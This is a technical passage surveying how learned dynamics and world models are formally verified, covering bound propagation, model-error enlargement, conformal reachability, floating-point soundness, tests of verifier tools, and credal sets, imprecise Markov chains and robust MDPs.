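Another way to avoid the choice is to bound the rendering itself. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) works with Gaussian splats, which describe a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs. It uses linear bound propagation to enclose every image that a range of camera positions can produce, for scenes with more than 100,000 blobs and images with more than 10,000 pixels. The scene can vary too, so changes in the surroundings can be represented as changes to the blobs rather than as latents.

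### Why large latent world models are out of reach

World models for reinforcement learning are much larger and work differently. The Dreamer family of models compresses each image into an internal, or latent, state and predicts how that state changes after each action. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), the latent state has a recurrent part, which the network computes from the past, and a random part, which it samples. In DreamerV3, the random part consists of categorical variables, each taking one of a fixed list of values. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the agent learns from predicted latent states, not pixels. A verifier could therefore skip the pixels too, but several other obstacles remain.

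Layer normalisation can make interval bounds very loose because, unlike batch normalisation, it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the current input. For a layer with two values, x and 0, where x lies in [−1, 1], the mean is x/2 and the first output is x/2 divided by √(x²/4 + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This output always lies between −1 and 1, but interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and denominator separately, which gives about ±158 when ε = 10⁻⁵. An added rule can cap the output's magnitude at √(n − 1) for a layer of n values, but that is still 22.6 for n = 512.

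The recurrent part causes a similar loss. It usually updates its memory h with a gate, h′ = (1 − s)·h + s·c, where s lies between 0 and 1 and c is a new candidate value. If h and c start in [−1, 1], this weighted average never leaves [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the weights adding up to 1, so it returns [−2, 2] after one step and [−11, 11] after ten. A rule that bounds the whole gate as one operation would fix this particular problem.

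Sampling is harder to deal with. The network usually gives every category a nonzero probability, so a set guaranteed to contain every possible outcome must include all of them. With 32 variables of 32 values each, there are about 10⁴⁸ combinations, and the set gives almost no information about what the model predicts. Always choosing the most likely category would make the model deterministic, but a tiny change in the input could then switch the category.

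These problems get worse as networks grow, and Dreamer models have millions of parameters. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, the computed sets for a neural ODE with three hidden layers of 256 neurons grew without limit, although its trajectories stayed bounded. Learned dynamics models with three layers of 64 neurons could still be analyzed over 100 steps in about a minute.

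Even tight bounds on the latent state would need interpretation, because none of its coordinates represents distance to an obstacle. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a classifier to label latent states as safe or unsafe. A safety proof about the latent state then also depends on the classifier labeling states correctly.

Nobody appears to have published a sound bound on the latent dynamics of a Dreamer-sized model by late 2026. The method closest in purpose, by Nath and colleagues, learns a compact latent state from images, plans in it, and surrounds each plan with a tube that should contain the real system's latent states with a chosen probability. In 35 trials per task, a robot using the tubes always kept a rope clear of an obstacle, while the same planner without them succeeded in 69% to 78% of trials. However, the tubes are computed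 from a linear approximation of the network around the plan, and the guarantee has no separate term for the approximation error, so the tubes may not contain even the network's own predictions.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) trains camera-based controllers to have small computed output sets, but its final bound on the actions is only probabilistic. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that a verifier can analyse from the start, and cites latent models with measurable error as a sign that this is feasible. A small model like that of Nath and colleagues would be a natural one to verify first. Its predictor is a plain feedforward network without sampling, so CROWN could replace the linear approximation with linear bounds that hold throughout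 the tube.

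## What the bounds say about the real system

A sound bound on a dynamics model is proved only for the network, so even an exact reachable set can leave out the real system's state. Suppose the real system follows x′ = 1.1x + 0.01 and the trained model is x′ = 1.1x. If both start at 0, the model's exact reachable set is the single point 0 at every step, but the real state leaves that set after one step and reaches about 0.57 after 20.

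Published guarantees often cover only the network. Hu, Lan and Liu (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, used sound bounds to choose safe actions for a simulated wheeled robot. Their method was 10 to 100 times as fast as an exact mixed-integer method. The exact method's predictions matched the executed states to within about 10⁻⁹, so the tests almost certainly used the network itself as the robot. Hu and colleagues state that they did not consider model mismatch.

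### Enlarging the sets by the model error

Let g(x, u) be the real next state. Suppose that throughout some region of states and actions, the model's prediction f(x, u) is within d of g(x, u) in every coordinate. The standard repair widens each computed set by d on every side before using it as the next input:

Xₜ₊₁ = F(Xₜ, uₜ) + [−d, d]ⁿ,

where n is the number of state variables. The enlarged sets contain the real trajectory, by a two-line induction from the starting set:

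1. If the real state x is in Xₜ, then f(x, uₜ) is in F(Xₜ, uₜ), because F is sound.
2. The real next state is within d of f(x, uₜ) in every coordinate, so it is in Xₜ₊₁.

The proof holds only while the sets stay inside the region where d is valid. The analysis can check this at each step and must stop if a set extends outside that region.

The added error compounds in the same way as relaxation error in the width recursion. With a growth factor of 1.1, d = 0.01 and 20 steps, it adds

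0.01 × (1.1²⁰ − 1)/(1.1 − 1) ≈ 0.57

to each side. If the starting interval is [−0.1, 0.1], the model's own reachable set grows to a half-width of 0.67 and the enlarged set to 1.25. None of this extra width is wasted in the example above, since the real system started at 0.1 does reach 1.25.

Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, applied this repair in continuous time. They assumed that the model error takes its worst permitted value at every moment. In simulations of a ground robot and an aircraft, the enlarged sets overlapped an obstacle, although training had penalised collisions. They then worked backward from the obstacles to find the starting states that were still safe. They estimated the error limits from held-out data and assumed that such limits can be found. However, the proof requires d to hold at every state in the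 region, including states the data don't cover.

### Error bounds from dense data

One way to cover the states between data points is to limit how fast the error can change. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the bound

d = L·b + e,

where e is the largest error on the training points, b is the largest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the error, the most it can change per unit of distance. In a one-dimensional example with L = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e = 0.12, this gives d = 0.19.

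A network verifier can't supply L, because L depends on the unknown real system. Knuth and colleagues estimate it by drawing many batches of random pairs of points and recording the steepest slope in each batch. They then fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these slopes and take a cautious estimate of that limit. Each estimate is meant to be at least as large as the true constant with probability 97.5%. The method needs three such constants, so the whole guarantee holds with probability about 93%, and this figure is exact only as the batches become infinitely large. The real system must also be deterministic, because two outcomes from the same input would make the slope infinite.

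The method needs a lot of data. For a simplified quadrotor with six state variables and six controls, Knuth and colleagues used nine million training samples and another million to estimate L. They restricted the tilt to 9 degrees either way and assumed that one term of the dynamics was known. In 12 dimensions, a grid of nine million points has fewer than four points per coordinate. The resulting bound was 0.134, while the largest tracking error in their tests was about 0.01.

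The planner keeps model errors from compounding by requiring a correction at every step. If the system has at least as many controls as state variables, the controller can often choose an action that brings the model's prediction back to the planned state. When it does so at every step, the real state differs from the plan by at most d, the bound on the model's one-step error. An ordinary quadrotor has four rotors and 12 state variables, so it can't make such corrections.

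### Error bounds from calibration trajectories

Conformal prediction needs no Lipschitz constant and allows random noise. It sets the error bound from the errors on trajectories that training did not use. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, combine it with reachability analysis:

1. Train a network to predict all the steps of a trajectory directly from the starting state, and bound its outputs over the starting set.
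2. Record m new trajectories. Give each a score, which is its largest scaled prediction error at any step and in any coordinate.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the permitted probability of failure.
4. Convert this score back into an error for each step and coordinate, and enlarge the computed sets by those amounts.

A new trajectory from the same distribution lies inside the enlarged sets with probability at least 1 − ε, because its score is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 scores. With 1,000 trajectories and ε = 0.1, the method uses the 901st smallest score. The network predicts every step directly from the start of the trajectory, so the method never feeds the enlarged sets back into the network and the errors don't compound.

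Using one score per trajectory also takes less data than an earlier method, which bounded every coordinate at every step separately and added up the failure probabilities. With 12 state variables and 50 steps, the earlier method needs 600 bounds and at least 5,999 trajectories for an overall ε of 0.1. The single score needs only nine trajectories, though a bound based on so few would be erratic. With either method, limiting the failure probability to one in a million takes at least 999,999 trajectories.

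Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train the dynamics model and the controller together so that the conformal bounds stay narrow. On the cart-pole task, their controllers kept a useful safety guarantee for 50 steps or more, while none of the baselines had one beyond 20. Their settings also limit how strong the guarantee can be. They used 1,000 calibration trajectories with ε = 0.1 and then checked 2,000 new starting states. Even if every one of those states passes, their theorem gives a safety probability of only

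(1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.83,

where 0.03 allows for the finite number of starting states and 0.95 is the confidence level of that allowance. The theorem also assumes that the conformal guarantee holds for each starting state separately, whereas ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average. Subtracting 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9 avoids this assumption and gives almost the same result.

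A conformal set doesn't limit how far trajectories outside it can stray, and *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that it need not be close to the full reachable set. The usual guarantee also holds only on average over random draws of the calibration set. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter version that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the set actually computed.

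### Physical knowledge and the statistical steps

Physical knowledge can give an error bound that holds for every state. If engineers trust a set of equations, they can use CROWN to bound the difference between the network and the equations. They then add a limit on whatever the equations leave out. For example, gusts that accelerate a drone by at most 1 metre per second squared change its speed by at most 0.02 metres per second in a step of 0.02 seconds. The result is only as reliable as the equations and the limit on the gusts.

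Without such knowledge, a safety argument for the real system has four steps:

1. Bound the network's predictions.
2. Enlarge the sets by d.
3. Show that d holds under the conditions in which the data were collected.
4. Show that the system will operate under the same conditions.

Steps 1 and 2 are mathematical proofs. Steps 3 and 4 concern the real system, which engineers know only through a finite number of measurements, so the evidence for them is usually statistical.

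Hashemi and colleagues weaken the requirement in step 4 by allowing the distribution of trajectories to change by up to an amount τ that the user chooses, for instance by at most τ in the probability of any event. If τ is 0.05, a 90% guarantee requires roughly the 95th percentile of the scores instead of the 90th. If τ is 0.1 or more, the method can't give a 90% guarantee. The user can't tell from calibration data collected before the change whether τ is large enough.

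### Planning toward model errors

Step 4 is especially doubtful when a planner uses the model. A planner keeps the actions with the lowest predicted cost, and that prediction may be low because the plan is good or because the model is wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimised actions drive a world model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large.

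Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by executing the planner's current best plan after every round of its search. The planner samples 300 action sequences per round, keeps the best 30 and samples again near them. In one task, it uses a published image-based world model to guide an agent through a door in a wall. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this share was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

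Checking whether the predicted states look unfamiliar doesn't solve the problem. On the wall task, the predicted end states of all but one of the failing plans were as close to the training data as a real image. The best such test scored 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A check that worked better uses a small network to infer the sum of the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match that sum. This raised the success rate on the wall task from 39% to 76%, but it doesn't bound the error.

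These results are a reason to prefer error bounds that hold throughout a region. Such a bound covers every plan that stays in the region, however the planner found it. A conformal bound covers most trajectories from the calibration distribution. If the model's error exceeds the bound on one plan in ten, a round of 300 candidates contains about 30 such plans, and the search may favour them. Calibrating on the planner's own trajectories helps, but it has to be repeated whenever the model or the planner changes.

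Knuth and colleagues instead keep the planner close to its training data. On the quadrotor, their plans had an average maximum tracking error of 0.003. Plans from an ordinary planner often left the trusted region and averaged 10.6.

### Real-number proofs and floating-point programs

The network in the proof also differs from the program that runs it, because the proof uses real numbers while the program rounds after almost every operation. The program's result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In double precision, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

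Rounding inside the verifier can produce a false proof. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that exploited numerical errors in the optimisation solvers some verifiers use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity repeated the test in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), and three of the eight verifier set-ups that gave a result still missed the planted fault. Outward rounding prevents such errors in bound propagation because the computed interval then always contains the exact real-number result.

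An interval computed with outward rounding may still exclude the deployed program's output. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval contains the output if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations as the program, but not in general. Graphics processors can change that order from run to run.

One demonstration added neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. These neurons detect the precision or the order of a sum and then switch the network to wrong answers, which cut its accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. The hardest case adds 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it again. In that order the result is 512, and the verifier's interval contains only 512. If the program starts with the huge number, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. All ten verifier set-ups missed this case, although none of the eight software and hardware combinations tested triggered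 it. All ten also missed a network that reacted to a change of precision.

An attacker has to build such a network on purpose. In an ordinary dynamics model, rounding errors are usually far smaller than the model error. For both kinds of network, an engineer can bound the rounding error in each sum, carry these bounds through the later layers, and add the total to d. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error in a sum of n terms, added in any order, is at most about n·u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. For 256 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, this bound is about 0.00015. In the hardest case above, it is about 1,000 in double precision, so a verifier that used it would not have excluded 0. To choose u, the engineer has to know the lowest precision that the program uses.

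*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests software verification tools on the network's code, which specifies the number formats that idealised models omit. Earlier attempts to verify networks this way had mixed results.

### Testing the verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can also invalidate a proof, and they are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of image-recognition networks. The organisers later found the results unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

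Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verification tools on problems with known answers. They trained 26 networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to resist the usual searches for counterexamples everywhere else. This left 206 hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof that one of these problems has no counterexample must contain an error. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version used in the 2025 competition, in which every problem has a counterexample.

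Some verifiers also produce proofs that a separate program can check, but each method works only with a particular verifier. SoundnessBench tests classifiers, not analyses over many steps. Simulation is a simple way to check these analyses, and Wang and colleagues used it to find unsound sets computed by CORA.

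## Sets of states compared with sets of probability distributions

A reachable set contains every possible state but does not show how likely each one is. A probability distribution does, but engineers rarely know enough to choose a single distribution. A credal set is a compromise between the two. It is a closed convex set of probability distributions that contains every distribution consistent with the evidence. Convex means that the set also contains every weighted average of its members.

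### Lower and upper probabilities

The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts his argument that the available evidence may not justify any particular probability, so declining to name one need not be a sign of confusion. Peter Walley developed the standard mathematical theory in a 1991 book.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3. The probability of drawing green can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the credal set contains a distribution for each of these values.

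Three definitions turn a credal set C into numbers:

- The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in C gives it.
- The upper probability is the largest, which equals 1 minus the lower probability that the event does not happen.
- The lower expectation of a function g is the smallest expected value of g under any distribution in C.

In the urn, green and blue each have a lower probability of 0, but "green or blue" has a lower probability of 2/3, so lower probabilities don't add up as ordinary probabilities do.

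Walley interpreted the lower expectation of a bet as the upper limit on the prices a person is willing to pay for it, as Miranda explains in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*. Lower expectations are consistent if they follow three rules. A bet's lower expectation is at least its smallest payoff, multiplying the payoff by a positive number multiplies the lower expectation by the same number, and the lower expectation of two bets together is at least the sum of their separate lower expectations. If lower expectations are given for all bets and follow these rules, they come from exactly one credal set. Lower probabilities alone carry less information, because two credal sets can give every event the same lower probability but still give some bets different lower expectations.

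### The vacuous credal set

Suppose we know only that the next state lies in F(X), the output of a set-valued model. Every distribution on F(X) is then possible, and the set of all of them is called the vacuous credal set. The lower expectation of any function g is its minimum over F(X). No average can be lower than the minimum, and a distribution with all its weight on the minimising state attains it. Events get only two values:

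- The lower probability of an event is 1 if the event contains all of F(X), and 0 otherwise.
- The upper probability is 1 if the event overlaps F(X), and 0 otherwise.

An upper probability of 0 for the unsafe states proves that the step is safe. If their lower probability is 0 and their upper probability is 1, the bounds do not determine whether the step is safe.

Benavoli and Piga (2015) prove in *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering* that this correspondence persists from step to step. They propagate every combination of a distribution on X and a distribution of a bounded disturbance by the ordinary rules of probability, and the result is equivalent to the set of all distributions on the exact set of next states. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution that can explain a measurement leaves the distributions on the predicted states consistent with that measurement.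 If F over-approximates the next states, the credal set is also too large. Its lower probabilities may be too low and its upper probabilities too high, but never the reverse, so the bounds remain sound.

Benavoli and Piga also warn against replacing the vacuous set with a uniform distribution, which is only one of its members. For example, interval propagation through the earlier model x − ½ relu(x) returned [−1½, 1] after three steps from [0, 1]. A uniform distribution on this interval gives negative states a probability of 60%, although none is reachable.

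A credal set has to be convex, but the set of states it describes does not. In the earlier example of a parabolic arc, every convex shape that contained the arc also contained the distant point (0, 1). The vacuous credal set on the arc includes a distribution that puts half its weight on each end. This distribution has mean (0, 1) but gives no probability to states near that point.

### Adding up 100 errors

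What the vacuous set leaves out can matter a great deal when many small errors add up. Suppose a prediction accumulates 100 errors, each within ±0.1, and the model neither stretches nor shrinks them. The range of the total depends on what else we know:

| Knowledge about the errors | Range of their sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each is within ±0.1 | ±10 | Certain |
| Each also has mean zero, whatever the earlier errors were | ±3.9 | At least 99.9% |
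| They are independent and uniform on ±0.1 | About ±1.9 | 99.9% |

The second row follows from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. For n errors within ±c whose mean is zero given the past, it limits the probability that their sum S reaches s in either direction:

Pr(|S| ≥ s) ≤ 2·exp(−s²/(2nc²)).

Here nc² = 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the right-hand side falls to 0.001 at s = 3.9.

The proof bounds the average of e^(λS) for a positive number λ. Whatever happened before, each mean-zero error contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²c²/2), so n errors contribute at most exp(nλ²c²/2). Since e^(λS) is at least e^(λs) whenever S is at least s, the probability that S is at least s is at most exp(nλ²c²/2 − λs). Choosing λ = s/(nc²) minimizes this bound, and including sums of at most −s doubles it.

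The errors in the second row can still depend on one another. For example, each error could be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability until the sum reaches +3.4 or −3.4, and zero after that. The final sum is then +3.4 or −3.4 with a probability of about 0.13%, so no range narrower than ±3.4 contains the sum with 99.9% probability for every distribution in this credal set.

For the third row, each error has a standard deviation of 0.058, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.58. A normally distributed variable falls within 3.29 standard deviations of its mean 99.9% of the time, which gives ±1.9.

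The gap widens with the number of errors, n, because the certain range grows in proportion to n, while the other two ranges grow in proportion to its square root. For 10,000 errors, the first two rows become ±1,000 and ±39.

Each narrower range depends on an assumption that may be false. If the errors have a mean of 0.02 instead of zero, their sum averages 2 and will probably fall outside ±1.9. With a mean of 0.05, the sum averages 5, well outside ±3.9. In both cases, every error can still be within ±0.1.

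Learned dynamics models are likely to have such biases. If the network and the real system are both deterministic, the error is a fixed function of the state and action. A robot that passes through the same region many times makes nearly the same error each time, so the errors don't cancel. Planning can make this worse, because planners tend to select plans that rely on model errors. The range of ±10 allows for both effects, as long as the limit of ±0.1 holds.

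### Noise without a limit

With unbounded noise, sets of states give almost no information. Let

x′ = 0.9x + w,

where w is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Starting from x = 0, every real number is possible after one step. The reachable set is therefore the whole line, and the vacuous credal set gives every bounded region a lower probability of 0.

The distribution is much more informative. The standard deviation of x rises toward 0.1/√(1 − 0.9²) = 0.23, so at any given step x is within ±0.76 with probability at least 99.9%. The lower probability is still at least 99.9% if the noise's standard deviation is known only to be a constant between 0.05 and 0.1.

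Engineers can still use a set-valued analysis if they truncate the noise at a limit and account for the probability of exceeding it. The noise goes beyond ±0.4, or four standard deviations, about once in 16,000 steps, so the chance of this happening within 100 steps is at most 0.6%. Otherwise, the state stays within 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 of zero, so the range ±4 holds for all 100 steps with a probability of at least 99.4%. Working with the distribution gives a range of about ±0.92 at the same probability, because it accounts for how rarely large noise values of the same sign occur in a row.

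Both statements need a time limit. At every step, the noise has some chance of pushing the state out of any given bounded region, and over unlimited time it almost surely will. Invariant sets therefore cannot be used to prove that the state stays in a bounded region for all time, as they can when disturbances are bounded.

Credal sets can combine both kinds of knowledge. Benavoli and Piga see this as a main benefit of their reformulation and suggest filters that handle normally distributed measurement noise together with a bounded disturbance whose mean and variance are known.

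### Imprecise Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. In an imprecise Markov chain, each state has a credal set of next-state distributions instead of a single distribution.

Suppose the wind is either calm or gusty, and the chance that it switches in a given step is between 0.1 and 0.3 in both directions. Let u be the upper probability that it is gusty now. Gusty wind stays gusty with a probability of at most 0.9, and calm wind turns gusty with a probability of at most 0.3, so the next upper probability is

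u′ = 0.9u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.6u.

In the same way, the lower probability l becomes 0.1 + 0.6l. If the wind starts calm, the probability that it is gusty after three steps is between 0.196 and 0.588. In the long run the interval approaches [0.25, 0.75], whatever we knew at the start.

With more states, the calculation runs backward:

1. Start with a function g of the final state, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
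2. For each state, compute the lower expectation of g one step ahead. These values form a new function of the state.
3. Repeat with the new function until the start is reached.

Researchers prefer lower expectations to listing the extreme points of the credal set because the number of extreme points grows rapidly with time, as Škulj explains in *Computing bounds for imprecise continuous-time Markov chains using normal cones* (2020). The backward calculation relies on what *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2016) calls the law of iterated lower expectation, which lets an analysis handle time points one at a time instead of all together.

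*Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2019) distinguishes between different readings of the same interval of switching probabilities. In the narrowest reading, one unknown matrix of transition probabilities applies at every step. In the widest, the probabilities may change from step to step and depend on the whole history, as long as they stay in the credal sets. The backward calculation gives bounds for the widest reading. For the wind after three steps, both readings give the same interval, because the upper bound always uses a switching probability of 0.3 from calm and 0.1 from gusty, and the lower bound always uses the reverse.

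### A coin with an unknown but fixed bias

The two readings can differ when the event involves several steps. Suppose a coin lands heads with the same unknown probability p on every toss. The probability of heads then tails is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

A recursive calculation handles one toss at a time. After the first toss, the upper probability of tails on the second is 1, because p could be 0. Before the first toss, the upper probability of heads on the first is also 1, because p could be 1. The recursive upper probability of heads then tails is therefore 1, although the probability for any single coin is at most 0.25. For ten tosses that alternate between heads and tails, the true maximum is about 0.001, but the recursive upper probability is still 1.

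Narrower credal sets reduce the gap between the two models' bounds. Suppose the probability of switching from calm to gusty wind is between 0.1 and 0.3. If it is fixed, the probability that calm wind stays calm for one step and then turns gusty is at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The recursive model lets the switching probability change between steps, which raises the maximum to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

Even an exactly known probability can become imprecise in this way. Miranda describes two urns, each with a red ball, a green ball and a third ball that is red or green. The third ball's colour is unknown but the same in both urns. The chance of drawing red from the first urn and green from the second is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, whichever colour the third balls are. (Miranda's survey prints 4/9 here by mistake.) An analysis that does not include the constraint that the colours match can only place the chance between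 1/9 and 4/9.

For other questions, the two models give the same bounds. If the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected number of heads in 100 tosses is between 40 and 60 under both, because the same bias is the worst case on every toss.

### Rectangularity

A set of transition probabilities is rectangular if it contains every combination of the distributions allowed for each state and action, so choosing a distribution for one never restricts the choice for another. Škulj uses the equivalent term "separately specified rows" for matrices of transition rates. In the coin example, the state has to record which toss comes next, and a rectangular set then lets each toss have a different bias.

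The concept is central to robust Markov decision processes, in which a decision-maker chooses actions and an imagined adversary chooses the worst permitted transition probabilities. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that rectangularity can make policies overly conservative. Researchers accept rectangularity mainly because it makes the problem tractable. According to a table in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), optimal policies for rectangular convex sets can be computed in polynomial time, while the problem is NP-hard without rectangularity.

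Garud Iyengar, who introduced one of the standard models in 2005, acknowledged this trade-off. In a passage reproduced in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), he writes that the transition probabilities are fixed but imperfectly known, so the appropriate model would have an adversary who chooses only once. Because that model is NP-hard to solve, he lets the adversary choose again at every step. He also proves that this gives the adversary no advantage when the set is rectangular and the policy doesn't change over time. The result doesn't apply to the coin, because the set of fixed-bias models isn't rectangular.

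Fixed but unknown probabilities are hard to handle, as replacing the coin with a many-sided die shows. Suppose the die has a fixed but unknown bias, and some pairs of its faces are linked. By a 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the largest possible probability that two successive rolls show linked faces is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of faces that are all linked to one another. For a coin with its two sides linked, k = 2 and this probability is ½, which is ¼ for heads then tails plus ¼ for tails then heads. Finding k is NP-hard. The recursive model avoids this problem by returning 1 whenever any two faces are linked.

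*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a reward of this form to prove that evaluating even a single policy is NP-hard when all transitions share one unknown distribution. Earlier papers had claimed that such shared factors could be handled efficiently. The paper also shows that the usual step-by-step calculation does not account for the sharing, since it gives the same result for the shared-factor set as for a larger rectangular one.

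This may be unavoidable. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that when a non-rectangular set allows a step-by-step solution, one can construct a rectangular set that gives the same values for every policy.

### How far the likeness to re-boxing goes

Rectangularity and re-boxing both lose information by replacing a set of linked values with all combinations of the separate ranges. For two tosses of the coin, the permitted pairs of biases are (p, p), which form the diagonal of a square. The smallest box around the diagonal is the whole square, which includes the corner (1, 0), where heads then tails is certain. Similarly, the box around the diamond in the rotation example added the corner (1.27, 1.27).

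The remedies are similar too. In Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language, every unknown probability has a name, and steps that use the same name share the same value, much like the shared symbols in a zonotope. In one of their examples, a fair coin toss determines whether a game can pay 10 or −10. A second coin, with unknown bias a, determines whether the game pays that amount or nothing. If a is the same in both cases, they cancel and the expected payoff is 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two uses of a as unrelated and returns [−5, 5], which would be correct if the two cases used different coins with separate unknown biases.

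Tracking where the same unknown appears can take a lot of computation, because the exact method tries both extremes of every unknown and so needs 2ᵏ calculations for k of them. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) drops some of the links between parameters in a network of random variables. This gives a guaranteed upper bound on an event's probability in time proportional to the size of the compiled model. In the paper's experiments the bound was often nearly tight, so dropping links doesn't always loosen it much.

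The two methods differ in how errors grow. If two functions of the state differ by at most d everywhere, their lower expectations also differ by at most d, because averaging never magnifies a difference. So if loose credal sets change each one-step lower expectation by at most e, they change the result after T steps by at most Te. With e = 0.01 and 50 steps, this bound is 0.5. In the width recursion for boxes, the same e and a growth factor of 1.1 added 11.6 to the width over 50 steps, because each error was magnified at every later step. The backward calculation also doesn't need to enclose intermediate credal sets in a simple shape, so it has no wrapping effect of its own.

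The total error can also stay bounded over any number of steps. In the wind example, each step multiplies earlier differences by 0.6, so errors of e per step never add up to more than e/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5e. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, prove a general result of this kind for imprecise Markov processes in continuous time. If all the permitted processes bring any two distributions closer together at a common rate, the credal sets converge exponentially to a single invariant set from every starting point. These results limit the effect of enlarging the one-step credal sets, but they don't recover links between steps that the rectangular model has dropped, such as the coin's fixed bias.

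A rectangular model can be correct, whereas the corner that re-boxing adds is never reachable for the network. If someone may swap the coin between tosses, heads then tails really can have a probability of 1. Wind and other drivers' behaviour may also change at every step, but a drone's mass usually stays the same during a flight. Such a constant is best treated as part of the state, like the sun's height in the braking task. For a coin that is never swapped, this means computing p(1 − p) for each bias and then taking the maximum, which is easy for one unknown but quickly becomes impractical for many.

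### Infra-Bayesian models

Credal sets raise a further problem when an agent decides again after making observations. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. If the first toss is tails, the agent receives 1. If it is heads, the agent can either take 0.5 or bet on the second toss, receiving 1 for heads and nothing for tails. The table shows the expected value of each plan before the first toss.

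| Plan after heads | Bias 0.1 | Bias 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the second toss | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Take 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The agent should plan to bet. But once the first toss has come up heads, the worst-case value of the bet is only 0.1. An agent that updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and then recomputes the worst case will therefore abandon the better plan and take the 0.5, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

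A rectangular model prevents this reversal by letting the second toss have a different bias from the first. The bet then looks bad from the beginning, and the agent plans to take 0.5. Its decisions are consistent, but if the coin's bias is fixed, the agent's worst-case value falls from 0.91 to 0.55. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes research on risk measures that links rectangularity to consistency over time.

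Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI safety research, uses a different update. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the version for finitely many outcomes. Each element of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it gives a payoff f the value

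λ·E_μ[f] + b.

The lower expectation is the smallest of these values. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this is the lower expectation of an ordinary credal set. After an observation, the update keeps the part of each distribution that is consistent with the observation and adds the expected payoff of the excluded outcomes to the offset.

In the example, after heads, the first bias has a weight of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9, and the second has a weight of 0.9 and an offset of 0.1. The bet is therefore still worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.91 under the first bias and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91 under the second. The agent keeps its plan, and the two tosses still share the same bias. For this to work, the agent has to know what it would have received if the observation had been different.

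Part of the motivation for infra-Bayesianism is that no practical list of hypotheses contains a complete description of the real world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave much of the environment's behaviour open and still be correct, as long as it allows the real behaviour. A set-valued model enlarged by a valid error bound has the same property. If the set leaves out the real behaviour, the lower expectation gives no guarantee about that behaviour.

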